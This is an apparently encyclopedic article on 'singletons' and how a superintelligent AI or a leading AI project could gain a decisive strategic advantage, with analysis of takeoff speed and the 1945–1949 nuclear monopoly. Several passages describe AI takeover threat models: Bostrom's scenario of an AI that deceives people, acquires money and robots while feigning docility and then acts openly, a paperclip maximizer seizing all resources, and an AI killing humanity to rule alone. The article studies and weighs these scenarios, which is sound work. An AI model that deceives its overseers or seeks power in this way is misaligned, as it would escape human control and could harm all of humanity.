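# Superintelligent AI as the most likely route to a singleton

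## What a singleton is and what it is not

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level and nobody else can challenge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in the early 2000s, defined it broadly enough that the agency could be a government, a company or a machine.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could have these powers without using them, like a ruler who could set every tax rate on Earth but leaves the matter to local parliaments.

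The term "singleton" covers such different arrangements because all of them could solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but each party has reason to act alone. In an arms race, the standard example, both sides would be richer and safer without the race, but neither dares to stop first. Bostrom argues that an intelligent species that can solve such problems may develop very differently in the long run from one that cannot.

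### The forms it could take

A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both be singletons. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) also counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, even if they don't merge into one state.

A machine could hold the same position if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. This is usually assumed to require superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No such system exists yet. One could arise through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid growth in AI capability that occurs because AI does the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing AI is intellectual work, a system that did it better than its human designers could build a better successor, which could then do the same.

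How a ruling AI would use its power depends in part on alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably does what somebody intends. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives an example of failure in which a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. It also matters whose intentions the AI follows, because it could be perfectly aligned with a small group of owners. Bostrom warns in the same paper that such a group, if it controlled the first superintelligence, could choose its goals, and the future might then reflect only the group's idiosyncratic values. Even with better owners, alignment would not solve every problem. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that very rapid progress will bring,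 but people would have to start work on others, such as agreements to share power, before it arrives.

Bostrom's list also includes a "transcending upload". An upload is a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer, with its memories and values intact. Its owner, or the upload itself, could make it smarter by running it faster or giving it more computing power. Past some point it might work out further improvements unaided, and each improvement would make the next one easier. If this happened suddenly, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed roughly where they were. It could then stop anyone else from uploading and rule the world.

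The last two forms have no ruler in the ordinary sense. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts the values together with everyone who holds them as an "agency". In the other, a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another spreads until it is universal. Once enough people have adopted it and can check each other's compliance, holdouts do better by joining. If the code is detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour worldwide, it amounts to a singleton. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, gives a similarly loose condition, requiring only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

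This is a very broad use of the word "agency". People who share every value can still disagree about the facts, and they can still arm against each other if they cannot verify that their values are shared. Convergence on values would therefore need some procedure for settling disputes to function as a singleton. The moral code is the more convincing of the two because it comes with enforcement.

None of these forms has to be internally uniform or even noticeable. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could elect the people who run it. A superintelligent singleton might be practically undetectable in daily life if it only guaranteed security and attended to a few other minimal tasks of government. Bostrom thinks a singleton need not share the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as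 rigidity and a tendency to micromanage, although some would. It would not have to forbid experiments either, since it could step in later if one turned dangerous. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the reader Sebastian Hagen imagined an AI that lets human development continue normally and intervenes only to block existential catastrophes. He pointed out that whether a singleton has power is a separate matter from how much it uses that power. The inhabitants of such a world would be free only as long as the singleton allowed it.

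A singleton does not have to support a civilization and might obliterate the one it takes over, according to *Singleton*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's reference pages by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues. An AI that killed everyone and ran the planet alone would be a singleton, just as a world parliament would.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) uses "singleton" more narrowly, to mean a single AI agent that has pulled decisively ahead of everyone else. It contrasts this with a stable spread of power among many agents, which Millidge considers more probable. An argument against singletons in this narrow sense does not apply to world governments or binding alliances.

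### Borderline cases

Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, but it lacks both powers of a singleton. It cannot tax, its members keep their own armies, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto enforcement against itself. Bostrom considers it and the League of Nations the two most ambitious attempts so far at even a limited form of world government.

A hegemon that faces nuclear-armed rivals comes closer to being a singleton. It might write the rules of world trade and keep troops on every continent, but it cannot prevent a rival from destroying its cities, so it lacks supremacy in Bostrom's sense. The case is harder if only the hegemon has nuclear weapons, as the United States did from 1945 to 1949. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first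 year. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a great deal of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Even if the first reader is right, the United States was not a singleton in 1946, because it would have had to win a war to become one, and the Soviet government was still making its own decisions.

If every army in the world depended on one company's AI, the company would have leverage, but armies also depend on oil firms and chipmakers, and governments can seize those. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that an economically dominant firm seems much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Whether the company is a singleton therefore depends on whether confiscation would work. If soldiers can take over its data centres,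 it is a supplier with a strong bargaining position. If it can disable any army that moves against it, and no government can build a replacement for its AI in time, then nobody can threaten its supremacy, and it could dictate taxes and borders. It would then be a singleton even if it were still legally a private firm and its customers still had their own governments.

Two AIs under a treaty that neither can break may together be a singleton. Bostrom discusses a similar case in the 2004 paper. Advanced agents might be able to commit themselves verifiably and permanently to an alliance, perhaps with techniques for scanning minds and controlling motivation. Once such an alliance had no outside competitors, it would in effect be a global regime able to enforce basic laws on its members, and he calls it "a kind of singleton". The alliance would have to regulate its members' internal affairs well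 enough to prevent any challenge to the treaty from growing up inside them, and it would need some procedure for solving new coordination problems. If the two AIs had only promised not to attack each other and had no means of deciding anything further together, they would still be two separate decision-makers at the top, not a singleton.

A government that ruled all of Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies or alien civilizations were within reach of it. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once, though, if they were too far apart to affect each other. In both cases, the test is whether anyone outside the agency's control can affect it. Bostrom thinks a singleton could settle space without losing its status. It could give every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to any offspring, with stricter checks as technology improved.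 Or it could postpone settlement until it had the means of control. A world government that let colonists leave without such controls would eventually stop being a singleton, even if it still ruled all of Earth.

### The singleton hypothesis

A person can accept the definition of a singleton without expecting one to form. The singleton hypothesis is the separate prediction that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one. In 2002 Bostrom called this an open question. In the 2005 note he still treats it as open, but gives his opinion that the hypothesis is "more likely true than not", without giving a numerical probability.

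The singleton hypothesis is weaker than it sounds because the definition of a singleton is so wide. A worldwide moral code would make the hypothesis true, and so would a machine that had exterminated humanity. Someone can accept the hypothesis and still think a world government is very unlikely.

One of Bostrom's reasons is the historical trend towards larger political units. Human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and there are now also multinational organizations, regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it ends in a single unit. This is probably the weakest of his reasons, because there is only one such history to extrapolate from, and it has had large reversals. The break-up of the European empires in the twentieth century, for example, multiplied the number of independent states. The best objection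 comes from Bostrom himself. The 2004 paper opens by arguing that evolution can't be trusted to keep improving things, because past progress may have been luck and even a robust trend can end. Both points apply equally to a trend towards political integration.

Technology is a better argument for expecting a singleton. Surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI could all make it easier for one agency to govern everyone, but cryptography could make it harder, at least for a singleton that relies on strong central control. Technology might also produce a singleton more abruptly, if one agency gained a decisive lead through AI or molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) and used it to keep others from catching up.

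Support for creating a singleton could also grow gradually if problems that only a singleton can solve get worse. A catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations, for example, each followed a world war. Bostrom also allows that people may resist creating a singleton if they see that the drawbacks and risks outweigh the benefits.

A singleton, once formed, might last forever, because security technologies would let it suppress every internal challenge. Bostrom mentions this without using it as an argument for his hypothesis that a singleton will eventually form, but it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. If the chance of a singleton forming in any given century were 1 percent, an invented figure, and no singleton ever fell, the chance that one had formed would pass one half after about 7,000 years. This assumes that humanity survives that long and that the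 chance per century stays constant. Independent settlements scattered across space could bring that chance close to zero, so the hypothesis depends a good deal on whether a singleton forms before people spread out.

### Whether a singleton would be good

How likely a singleton is and how desirable it would be are separate questions, so someone could think one almost certain and still dread it. Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and his case for them concerns singletons "of a good type".

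Such a singleton could prevent arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war, and a race to colonize space. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, colonizers competing without a singleton use up the resources of the cosmos, because those who put everything into sending out more probes outpace the rest. A singleton could also prevent the extreme inequality that would result if one state or elite got a decisive technology first and used it against everyone else, though that state or elite might form a singleton of its own.

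The remaining advantage of a singleton concerns evolution, the subject of most of Bostrom's 2004 paper. If uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, their numbers would grow faster than any economy, until average income fell to subsistence. Uploads that spent time on music, friendship or play would then lose ground to uploads that only worked. In one version, the survivors live in unending drudgery. In a worse one, they hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialized modules because it is efficient, until the economy is rich and busy but nobody in it is conscious. A single country could tax the uploads that only worked and subsidize the rest, but this would make it less productive than countries that did not, and selection would then operate between countries. Only an agency with no outside competitors could keep the subsidy going. This reasoning is sound if evolution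 would take this course, but Bostrom says there is no strong reason either for or against assuming that it would.

The same absence of competitors makes a bad singleton so dangerous. When a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, inventions made elsewhere filter in, and the example of better-run countries encourages reform. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it as a precaution. That helps only if the singleton is good to begin with and stays good enough not to abolish the variety when it becomes inconvenient.

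A lesser drawback of some singletons is that they would add layers of bureaucracy. Whether the gains from coordination would outweigh this depends on how the singleton is organized and how serious the problems are that only it can solve. Creating a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could be very dangerous, and in some situations trying to prevent one could be too.

Bostrom took the dangers of a singleton seriously from the start. His 2002 catalogue of existential risks (threats that could cause human extinction or permanently cripple humanity's potential) includes three possible singletons: a misguided world government that stops technological progress forever, a repressive global regime, and a single selfish upload that takes over the world.

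Others have been more approving. In November 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, published a post titled "Singletons Rule OK". *Seq Rerun Singletons Rule OK* summarises his position as being that it is possible to create a singleton that will not do nasty things, and that this may be better than a world where many agents compete for resources, with constant defence and deterrence as their only security. This compares a well-made singleton with a badly ordered plurality, so it gives no reason to prefer just any singleton. Bostrom is more guarded in the 2004 paper. He argues that even if a singleton were the only way to avoid the evolutionary disaster, what to promote now would be "a separate question", because creating one could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

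## Decisive strategic advantage: how one AI project could come to rule

In the 2005 note, Bostrom treats a technological breakthrough as one of several routes to a singleton and gives it only a few lines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he devotes a whole chapter to whether an intelligence explosion could put one AI project so far ahead of all others that it could dictate the future. There he treats a singleton chiefly as something the winning project might establish.

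Bostrom kept his broad definition of "singleton", but he now examined in detail how one could arise from a race that a single project wins. Much of the reasoning had already appeared in writing about nanotechnology and in a long public argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson.

### From nanotechnology to AI

For the breakthrough route, Bostrom's note cites *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book on molecular nanotechnology by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler imagined tiny assemblers that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. In a passage quoted by Michael Anissimov, the writer Ed Regis reports that Drexler thought the first nation to have the technology would become the world's dominant power, "the Leading Force", and could build weapons against which no other country had a defence. Drexler concluded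 that the United States or another democracy had to get there first. A conference paper by Gubrud, which Bostrom's note also cites, treats nanotechnology and advanced artificial general intelligence together as a security problem for the first decades of this century.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Their main question was whether AI would "foom", meaning improve so suddenly, and in so few hands, that one project left everyone else behind. The posts by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later came out as a book.

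Yudkowsky's most useful contribution concerns supply chains. *Seq Rerun Total Nano Domination* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarises his post as arguing that a small lead in nanotechnology might not be enough to take over the world, but a group that used it to get far ahead in robots could gain a great deal of power very fast. Yudkowsky started from the fact that computers help people design better computers, yet no country ever turned a lead in computing into rule over the others. A software firm with excellent tools still has to buy chips and electricity, which it cannot improve itself and which its competitors can also buy. A group whose machines could build solar cells and factories out of raw atoms would need nobody else, so it could use each improvement to make the next.

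Even then, Yudkowsky did not think the leader would automatically win. Machines could approach full self-replication gradually, making half of their own parts, then 90 percent, then 99. By the time one country's machines could make all of their parts, its rivals would have machines nearly as good, as well as nuclear missiles. The leading country would also have to design weapons or surveillance systems before it could govern anyone. Yudkowsky thought the race would become much less stable once research was also done inside computers. If uploaded human minds ran 10,000 times faster than people, a 50-minute lead would be worth about a year of research. He did not expect this particular future, but used it to illustrate how a race becomes more precarious as each racer depends less on the outside world.

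Hanson disagreed about the facts. An Econlib post that sides with him says that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, without a dramatic advantage for whoever moved first. Hanson had worked in AI research for nine years, and in a remark that KatjaGrace quotes, he says he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting many details right mattered far more. If AI progresses this way, no single insight will give one team a lead that others can't close.

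Hanson also disliked the talk of winning. He thought a project that announced its AI would take over the world was declaring total war on everybody else, and if AIs could not in fact take over so easily, the announcement might start a serious conflict for nothing. In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied by distinguishing having the option to take over from using it. He called a technology "winner-take-all" if, other things being equal, some local group tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. Whether the group takes the option, and whether it then shoots people or leaves them alone, are separate questions. Hanson replied that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he shared the assumptions, which suggests that they disagreed more about forecasts than about values.

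### What the term means

According to Pimpale in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the exact phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. On page 78, Bostrom defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable [an AI project] to achieve complete world domination". Like Yudkowsky's option, the advantage is an ability that its holder might never use.

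The words "and other" matter in the definition because technology alone doesn't determine whether someone has a decisive advantage. If Panama had been the only nuclear power in 1945, it would not have conquered the world. The advantage also depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

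Complete world domination is a very high bar, and lesser advantages can be mistaken for it. A company that brings the best AI to market first may earn a fortune while its competitors, the courts and the world's armies remain in place. KatjaGrace points out that AI could even become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners might run copies of it for their own purposes. She considers this the usual way for a technology to spread.

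Military superiority can also fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Idea of Strategic Superiority* lists several purposes of American superiority over the Soviet Union, including deterring Soviet challenges in a crisis and dominating any nuclear escalation that followed. A country could achieve both and still be unable to disarm or govern its opponent.

An AI could kill most of humanity without ever ruling, so showing that no AI could take over the world would not show that AI is safe. For example, the AI's attack might destroy the AI too, in which case it would never have had a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition. Some work on AI risk therefore uses a weaker notion, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious worldwide harm with at least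 10 million deaths.

Pimpale would change the definition so that an advantage is decisive only if its holder has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, while continuing to develop its own. A germ that killed 99 percent of humanity might give a terrorist group such an advantage, but no democracy would use it. His definition is sensible for listing threats but less helpful for judging whether a leader would take over, because it settles part of that question in advance.

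### The argument in five steps

Bostrom does not number his premises, but his reasoning from an AI race to a singleton comes to roughly this:

1. Somebody builds superintelligence before anyone else does.
2. At that point the leader is far ahead in capability, as well as some months or years ahead in time.
3. The leader can convert its capability into power over the physical world.
4. The leader uses that power to stop its rivals.
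5. The rivals cannot undo the result.

If all five premises are true, the leader becomes a singleton or puts one in place. Because the argument needs all five, it is less likely to hold than any one premise suggests. As a hypothetical example, if each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent.

The argument has had influential supporters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) found much the same reasoning in statements by AI executives and strategists, and named it the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents generally add that the people who build superintelligence will be able to control it. Bostrom's version does not need this assumption, because the AI itself could be the ruler.

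If anyone builds superintelligence, one project will probably finish first, so the main doubt is whether anyone will build it. Many are trying. Amadori and colleagues list companies that exist mainly to build it, as well as established firms such as Meta and Alibaba that have made it a goal. The earliest forecasts they report from believers in the doctrine are for 2026 to 2029. Bostrom also considers a joint project by many states, which could have a good chance of finishing first if any rival had to stay small to escape detection.

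**The lead is large.** According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a small initial lead could grow rapidly once one group automates AI research. Bostrom found that rivals in strategically important technologies have typically been a few months to a few years apart, so whether a typical lead is large enough depends heavily on how fast the takeoff is.

The main reason to doubt that a lead would last is that followers can usually copy the leader. Bostrom replies that copying may get harder as the gap widens. A cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front, and an AI project that falls too far behind might likewise be unable to use ideas that only work on the leader's more advanced systems. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe, though the project around it would still employ people for as long as it needed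 them.

Paul Christiano disagreed in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, arguing that a small group with better technology will normally still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, and will do better by selling what it has. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A reader, diegocaleiro, objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy if it can overcome the armies that might stop it, or steal faster than others produce. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that AI looked better suited to production than to war.

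A project that started with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the same total, so Christiano's estimate is a much stronger objection to a takeover by a small laboratory than to one by a giant company or a state.

**Capability becomes physical power.** Bostrom names six kinds of task at which a superintelligence would excel: improving its own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI good at the first could use it to gain the other five skills. Even if it began only as software, it could earn or steal money, hire people, deceive others into helping it and take control of robots or automated laboratories. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI does this covertly while pretending to be docile, and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy.

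A state with an obedient superintelligence could act openly. Amadori and colleagues list weapons from the strategic literature, including huge coordinated drone swarms, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and automated factories that mass-produce arms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concludes in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

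Readers of KatjaGrace's post argued over a historical example of small groups using superior means to take power. JoshuaFox pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred men, and that two such conquests are unlikely to be luck. Others replied that European diseases had greatly helped the Spanish, and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote forecasts of AI progress, thought the rebels made the parallel closer, because an AI might also find human allies, perhaps by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge. The diseases are a stronger objection to the parallel, since the Spanish brought them by accident.

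This premise has the least evidence behind it. Pimpale reports the usual doubts: a new weapon may need energy, materials and slow physical experiments as well as intelligence, armed forces may struggle to integrate it, and it may fail when first used in a real conflict. A superintelligence could run fewer physical experiments by choosing them well and simulating others. How much this would help is unknown and probably differs between weapons. A cyberattack needs little more than computers, while a missile shield requires building thousands of interceptors.

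**The leader uses its power.** For some AIs this would be a simple choice. *Singletons Rule OK* describes an AI that could take over the world and only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Its payoff is 1,000 if it takes over and 10 if it doesn't, so it takes everything, including the atoms that people are made of. Human leaders have more complicated motives, which Bostrom examines using the American nuclear monopoly.

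**Rivals cannot undo the lead.** The leader could shut down all competing projects, by threats or by force, and then stay ahead permanently. It would not have to destroy every other AI. When a reader of KatjaGrace's post objected that some small AI could always survive in a corner or flee into space, Sebastian Hagen replied that a ruling AI could tolerate others as long as it limited their power. Nuclear retaliation, or sabotage before the leader was ready, might still prevent this. Amadori and colleagues note that even a state that won an AI race might not remain stable.

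Rivals can only react to a lead they know about. In 1949 British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, though some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* expects no comparable way to detect advances in AI. This would help a leading project finish its work unnoticed. But the project would also struggle to see how far its rivals had got, and might strike in the mistaken belief that it had a decisive advantage.

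### The nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Bostrom calls the American nuclear monopoly a "vaguely analogous" case. He writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, during the monopoly and for some time afterwards.

The United States could have tried to form a singleton by force. That would have meant building up its nuclear arsenal as fast as possible, then threatening to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, and destroying it if the threat failed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. According to Pimpale, some senior American officers did too, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. He quotes President Eisenhower's reaction to the expected death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the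 bodies off the streets."

The alternative was to hand the monopoly to a world authority strong enough to keep it. The United States proposed something like this in the 1946 Baruch Plan. A United Nations agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and all nuclear technology, and the United States would have given up its bombs. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that a great power caught cheating could not block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan.

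Aschenbrenner wants to try a similar bargain with AI. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win the race, it should offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for non-proliferation and safety rules. He expects them to accept because they will know they cannot win. Stalin had no such reason to accept, since his own bomb programme was under way with the help of spies. The offer therefore depends on the other side seeing the lead and believing it cannot catch up, and a lead in AI may be very hard to see.

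### Why an AI might not hold back

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organization might decline to use a decisive advantage, and asks whether each would restrain a superintelligent AI. One is that people and governments usually value additional resources less the more they already have. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and no sane government would risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so an AI that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent between taking and refusing them, and would take either if the odds were slightly better.

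Many people also refuse to do certain things whatever the reward, or settle for an outcome that is good enough. Others hold back because they cannot predict what would happen, and revolutions often disappoint those who start them. An AI need not have such scruples, and a superintelligence might predict the consequences well enough that uncertainty would deter it less.

Conspirators have to fear one another as well. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest, 35 of the 60 can then turn on the other 25, and 20 of those 35 on the remaining 15. Anyone who foresees this has a good reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified AI would not have this reason for restraint, because it would have no factions.

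The last reason is the loss of life and money a takeover would involve, which depends more on the technology than on who holds it. Conquering the world with atomic bombs would have killed a huge number of people and required enormous spending. A government would find conquest far more tempting if it could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or use superb propaganda to persuade their populations to lay down their arms.

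Bostrom claims only that these restraints *need not* apply to an AI, so they still might. Developers could try to build an AI that cares little for additional resources, or one that refuses to seize power under any circumstances. Their success would depend on whether they could align the AI. The unity of an AI is also an assumption, because a project might run thousands of copies with different instructions, and these could come into conflict. If people controlled an obedient AI, their own caution would still restrain them somewhat, although they would need fewer accomplices.

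### Whether the monopoly was ever decisive

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker's retelling of Bostrom's chapter, concludes that "quintessentially human considerations" kept the United States from exploiting its nuclear advantage. This assumes that the advantage was decisive. In its first year as a nuclear power, the country had only a few bombs and no long-range missiles. Its bombers would have had to get past a Soviet air force and anti-aircraft defences that Lumifer, a reader of KatjaGrace's post, describes as pretty good. Lumifer also pointed to the Soviet recovery from the German invasion, and guessed that losing a few cities would only have given Stalin a reason to overrun the rest of Europe. Another reader thought that even a successful American bid for domination would have been very hard to sustain.

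The best opportunity may have come later. Pimpale dates the period in which only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, which extends some years past the first Soviet test. After that test, the United States no longer had a monopoly, but it had a much larger arsenal. Neither side could be sure how a war would end.

If the objection is right, the years from 1945 to 1949 are weak evidence of whether a leader with a decisive advantage would restrain itself, because the United States did not have one. Its leaders may have held back partly out of decency and partly because they might have lost. There is then no good precedent for or against the prediction that a future leader would take over, and it has to be judged by reasoning about motives.

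An AI project that had designed an unbeatable weapon would still need time to manufacture enough of them, unless the weapon was software or could build copies of itself. For a time the United States was the only country that knew how to build atomic bombs, but it still needed years to produce bombs and aircraft in quantity.

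## Takeoff speed: does a lead of months become a lead in power?

A project that is three months ahead of its nearest rival may have a slightly better AI or an overwhelmingly better one, depending on how much AI improves in three months. The "takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He does not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thinks a fast or moderate one is more likely.

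In a fast takeoff, the leader could reach superintelligence before a rival three months behind had begun its own takeoff. In a slow takeoff, a three-month lead would hardly matter, because rivals and governments would have years to catch up or step in. It is harder to judge how much the same lead would matter in a moderate takeoff.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom models the takeoff with a simple relation, which *Superintelligence 6* (2014), another instalment of KatjaGrace's reading group, sets out like this:

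rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into making a system smarter, whether it comes from the developers, the outside world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is the effort that each unit of improvement takes. Doubling optimization power doubles the speed of improvement, and so does halving recalcitrance. This relation is true by definition, so predicting takeoff speed also requires estimates of how the two quantities will change.

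Bostrom expects optimization power to rise as AI approaches human level, because success attracts money and researchers. It should rise much faster after what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Ordinary products contribute little to their own improvement. If Google made searching 10 percent faster, and its employees spent half a percent of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05 percent of their time. The next improvement would then come only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback becomes strong only when a product does most of its makers' work, as an AI that could do AI research would.

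Growth after the crossover depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, the AI's rate of improvement is proportional to its intelligence, and growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If it falls as the AI gets smarter, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives figures for Bostrom's hyperbolic model, in which intelligence has doubled by 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

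Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Developers might find one last key insight when everything else was ready. They could buy much more hardware, or let the AI read the whole internet. A comment under the reading-group post objects that a project would probably have already made the gains from hardware and reading by the time it reached human level. Language models support the objection about reading, since developers train them on much of the internet long before the models can do a researcher's job.

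Extra money may also speed up progress less than Bostrom expects. The same post finds that several measures of technical progress in renewable energy continued in almost straight lines even though government funding rose sharply around the 1979 oil crisis. This is only one example, but it suggests that optimization power depends on more than spending.

### What a three-month lead is worth

If two projects improve at the same steady exponential rate, the leader is 2^n times as capable as the other, where n is the lead divided by the doubling time. With a three-month lead and capability that doubles every six months, the leader is half a doubling ahead, or about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead is six and a half doublings, and the leader is about 90 times as capable.

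| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2 times |
| 2 weeks | 90 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 week | about 8,200 times | 20 times |

These figures assume that the follower has to go through every stage the leader went through, at the same speed, and stays three months behind. The lead shrinks if the follower can copy the leader's discoveries, and it disappears if the leader stops for three months to test its AI. The table shows that, at a two-week doubling time, cutting the lead from three months to one reduces the leader's advantage from 90 times to 4.5 times.

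The other weakness is that "capability" has no agreed unit. Ord (2026) uses chess ratings to illustrate the problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The Elo rating is based on a measure of strength, defined so that a player with 90 times another's strength has odds of 90 to 1 of beating them. Elo is a logarithm of that measure, so the same gap comes to about 780 points. Progress that is exponential in strength is therefore linear in Elo, and neither scale is wrong.

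Sometimes "capability" means efficiency, the amount of AI labour a project gets from each chip. Total labour is efficiency multiplied by the number of chips. A leader who was 90 times as efficient would have no more labour than a follower with 90 times as many chips, and a follower could cancel a 1.4-fold advantage by having 40 percent more chips than the leader. Efficiency also leaves out things that matter in a conflict, such as factories, weapons, allies and the willingness to use force.

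A modest technical lead can be enough to win a war. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, none of which were beyond Iraqi understanding. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. But the coalition did not try to govern Iraq. When the United States invaded Afghanistan ten years later, it failed to get the political outcome it wanted, even though many of the major weapons there dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989.

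### Whether a slower takeoff could be enough

In the 2014 reading group, Paul Christiano accepted that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved very quickly, especially if few people outside the project expected it. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to consider AI exceptional, since companies and countries have led in many technologies without coming to rule everyone else.

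Christiano's exception was an abrupt change in the relative value of different resources. Suppose a company owns 0.01 percent of the world's resources, mostly in the form of AI research capacity, and people suddenly realize that this capacity is worth more than almost everything else. The company might then hold 90 percent of the value of the world's resources without having grown. Christiano thought this not too likely, since the change would have to be abrupt and unforeseen, and he argued that clearer communication and better decisions could make it much less likely.

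In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even Christiano's picture of the future could produce a decisive advantage. Christiano had compared the future to the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replied that a lead of 30 years during the Industrial Revolution would have been enough to conquer the world, as if the Germany of 1939 had been transported to 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead should shrink to between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo argued that leads of that size are fairly common, and that a company could keep its discoveries secret for a few years more easily than a whole country could during the Industrial Revolution. He therefore put the chance that some project would get a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

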